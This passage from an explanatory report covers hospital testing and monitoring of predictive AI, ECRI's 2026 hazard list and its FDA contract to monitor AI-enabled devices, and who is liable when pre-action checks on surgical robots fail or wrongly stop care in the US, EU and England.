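US surveys are more encouraging but rely on what hospitals report about themselves. A study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive AI, mostly to estimate patients' risks, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals with more money, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test.

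That study used answers from 2023. In the following year's survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 61% because it includes hospitals that evaluated only a few models. In the same survey, 79% said they monitored at least some models after installation, but only 58% monitored all or most of their models.

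The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again in its 2026 survey, so newer figures should follow. None of these surveys shows how many hospitals test robots locally. An unchecked risk score is less dangerous than an unchecked robot, because a clinician usually decides how to act on the score.

### ECRI's hazard list and its contract with the FDA

ECRI, the US patient-safety organisation, publishes an annual list of technology hazards that many hospitals use to set priorities. Its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first and omits surgical robots. The chatbots in question are general ones such as ChatGPT and Claude, which aren't medical devices and whose answers don't go through any hospital check.

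Several other entries on ECRI's list matter for checking actions before they execute. The second is a sudden loss of electronic systems, which would disable any check that depends on the patient's record. The sixth is the underuse of medication safety technology around surgery, and the ninth is technology that prompts unsafe ways of working. The fifth, connecting a tube to the wrong line, can be prevented purely mechanically with connectors that fit only the right kind of line, but ECRI reports that US hospitals have been slow to adopt them.

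ECRI ranks hazards by expert judgement, weighing severity, frequency and other factors such as publicity and how preventable the hazard is. A hazard that drops off the list may therefore be as common as before. AI-enabled health technology came first in 2025, according to ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*, and its absence as a general category a year later doesn't mean the risk has gone.

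On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in US hospitals. It will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish the results on online dashboards, and test some devices in its own laboratory. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, so the laboratory tests can cover only a small share of them.

ECRI has not yet named its performance measures. For devices that act, it should count the actions proposed, the actions stopped, the actions stopped wrongly and the overrides. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months of data collection start after that, the full results can't appear before spring 2028. Robots without AI would fall outside the project.

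### Who is liable?

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it is unclear in the US who is responsible for validating AI models and who pays when they cause harm. No US statute appears to assign liability when a pre-action check fails, so injured patients have to rely on ordinary law. They can sue a clinician or hospital for failing to take reasonable care, or a manufacturer for selling a defective product or giving inadequate warnings.

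Suppose the hip robot's gate allows a harmful cut. The manufacturer may be liable if the boundary check was defective, the surgeon if he skipped the landmark check, and the hospital if it ignored a recall or let an unqualified surgeon operate. All three could share liability. A surgeon's approval of the plan doesn't automatically clear the manufacturer, especially if the screen didn't show the error.

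A US manufacturer's exposure to lawsuits also depends on how its device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, the stricter form of review. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left much more room for claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most surgical robots have used.

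The clearest robotic case, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), concerns permission to operate. A patient was seriously injured during his surgeon's first unsupervised prostate removal with a da Vinci robot, after two supervised ones. Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon, because the hospital bought the robot and decided who could use it. Suppliers in that state therefore can't assume that training the surgeon is enough.

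Since January 2026, a California law has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer does not disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep good logs. In England, NHS trusts are usually liable for their staff's negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective machines, but it is unsettled whether it covers software sold by itself.

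When a gate blocks a needed action, a patient who sues has to show that the stop was wrong and that it caused the injury. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the team couldn't restart it, so the surgeon finished without it. The patient sued the manufacturer and lost because he had no expert evidence of a defect or of a link to his injuries. The hospital may be liable after a stop if it had no manual instruments ready. If staff can't override a limit, a court would probably also ask who set it and whether there was another way to treat the patient.

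No reported decision seems to settle liability when a clinician overrides an AI gate and the patient is harmed. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would ask whether a reasonable clinician would have done the same with the information available. The warning would be evidence against the clinician, but a good reason for overriding it would be a defence, so clinicians should record their reasons as soon as the patient is safe.

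Jurors may treat the two kinds of mistake differently. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), people acting as jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Clinicians who fear such a verdict might obey false stops. The mock jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital that measures its gate's false stops may also protect the staff who override them.
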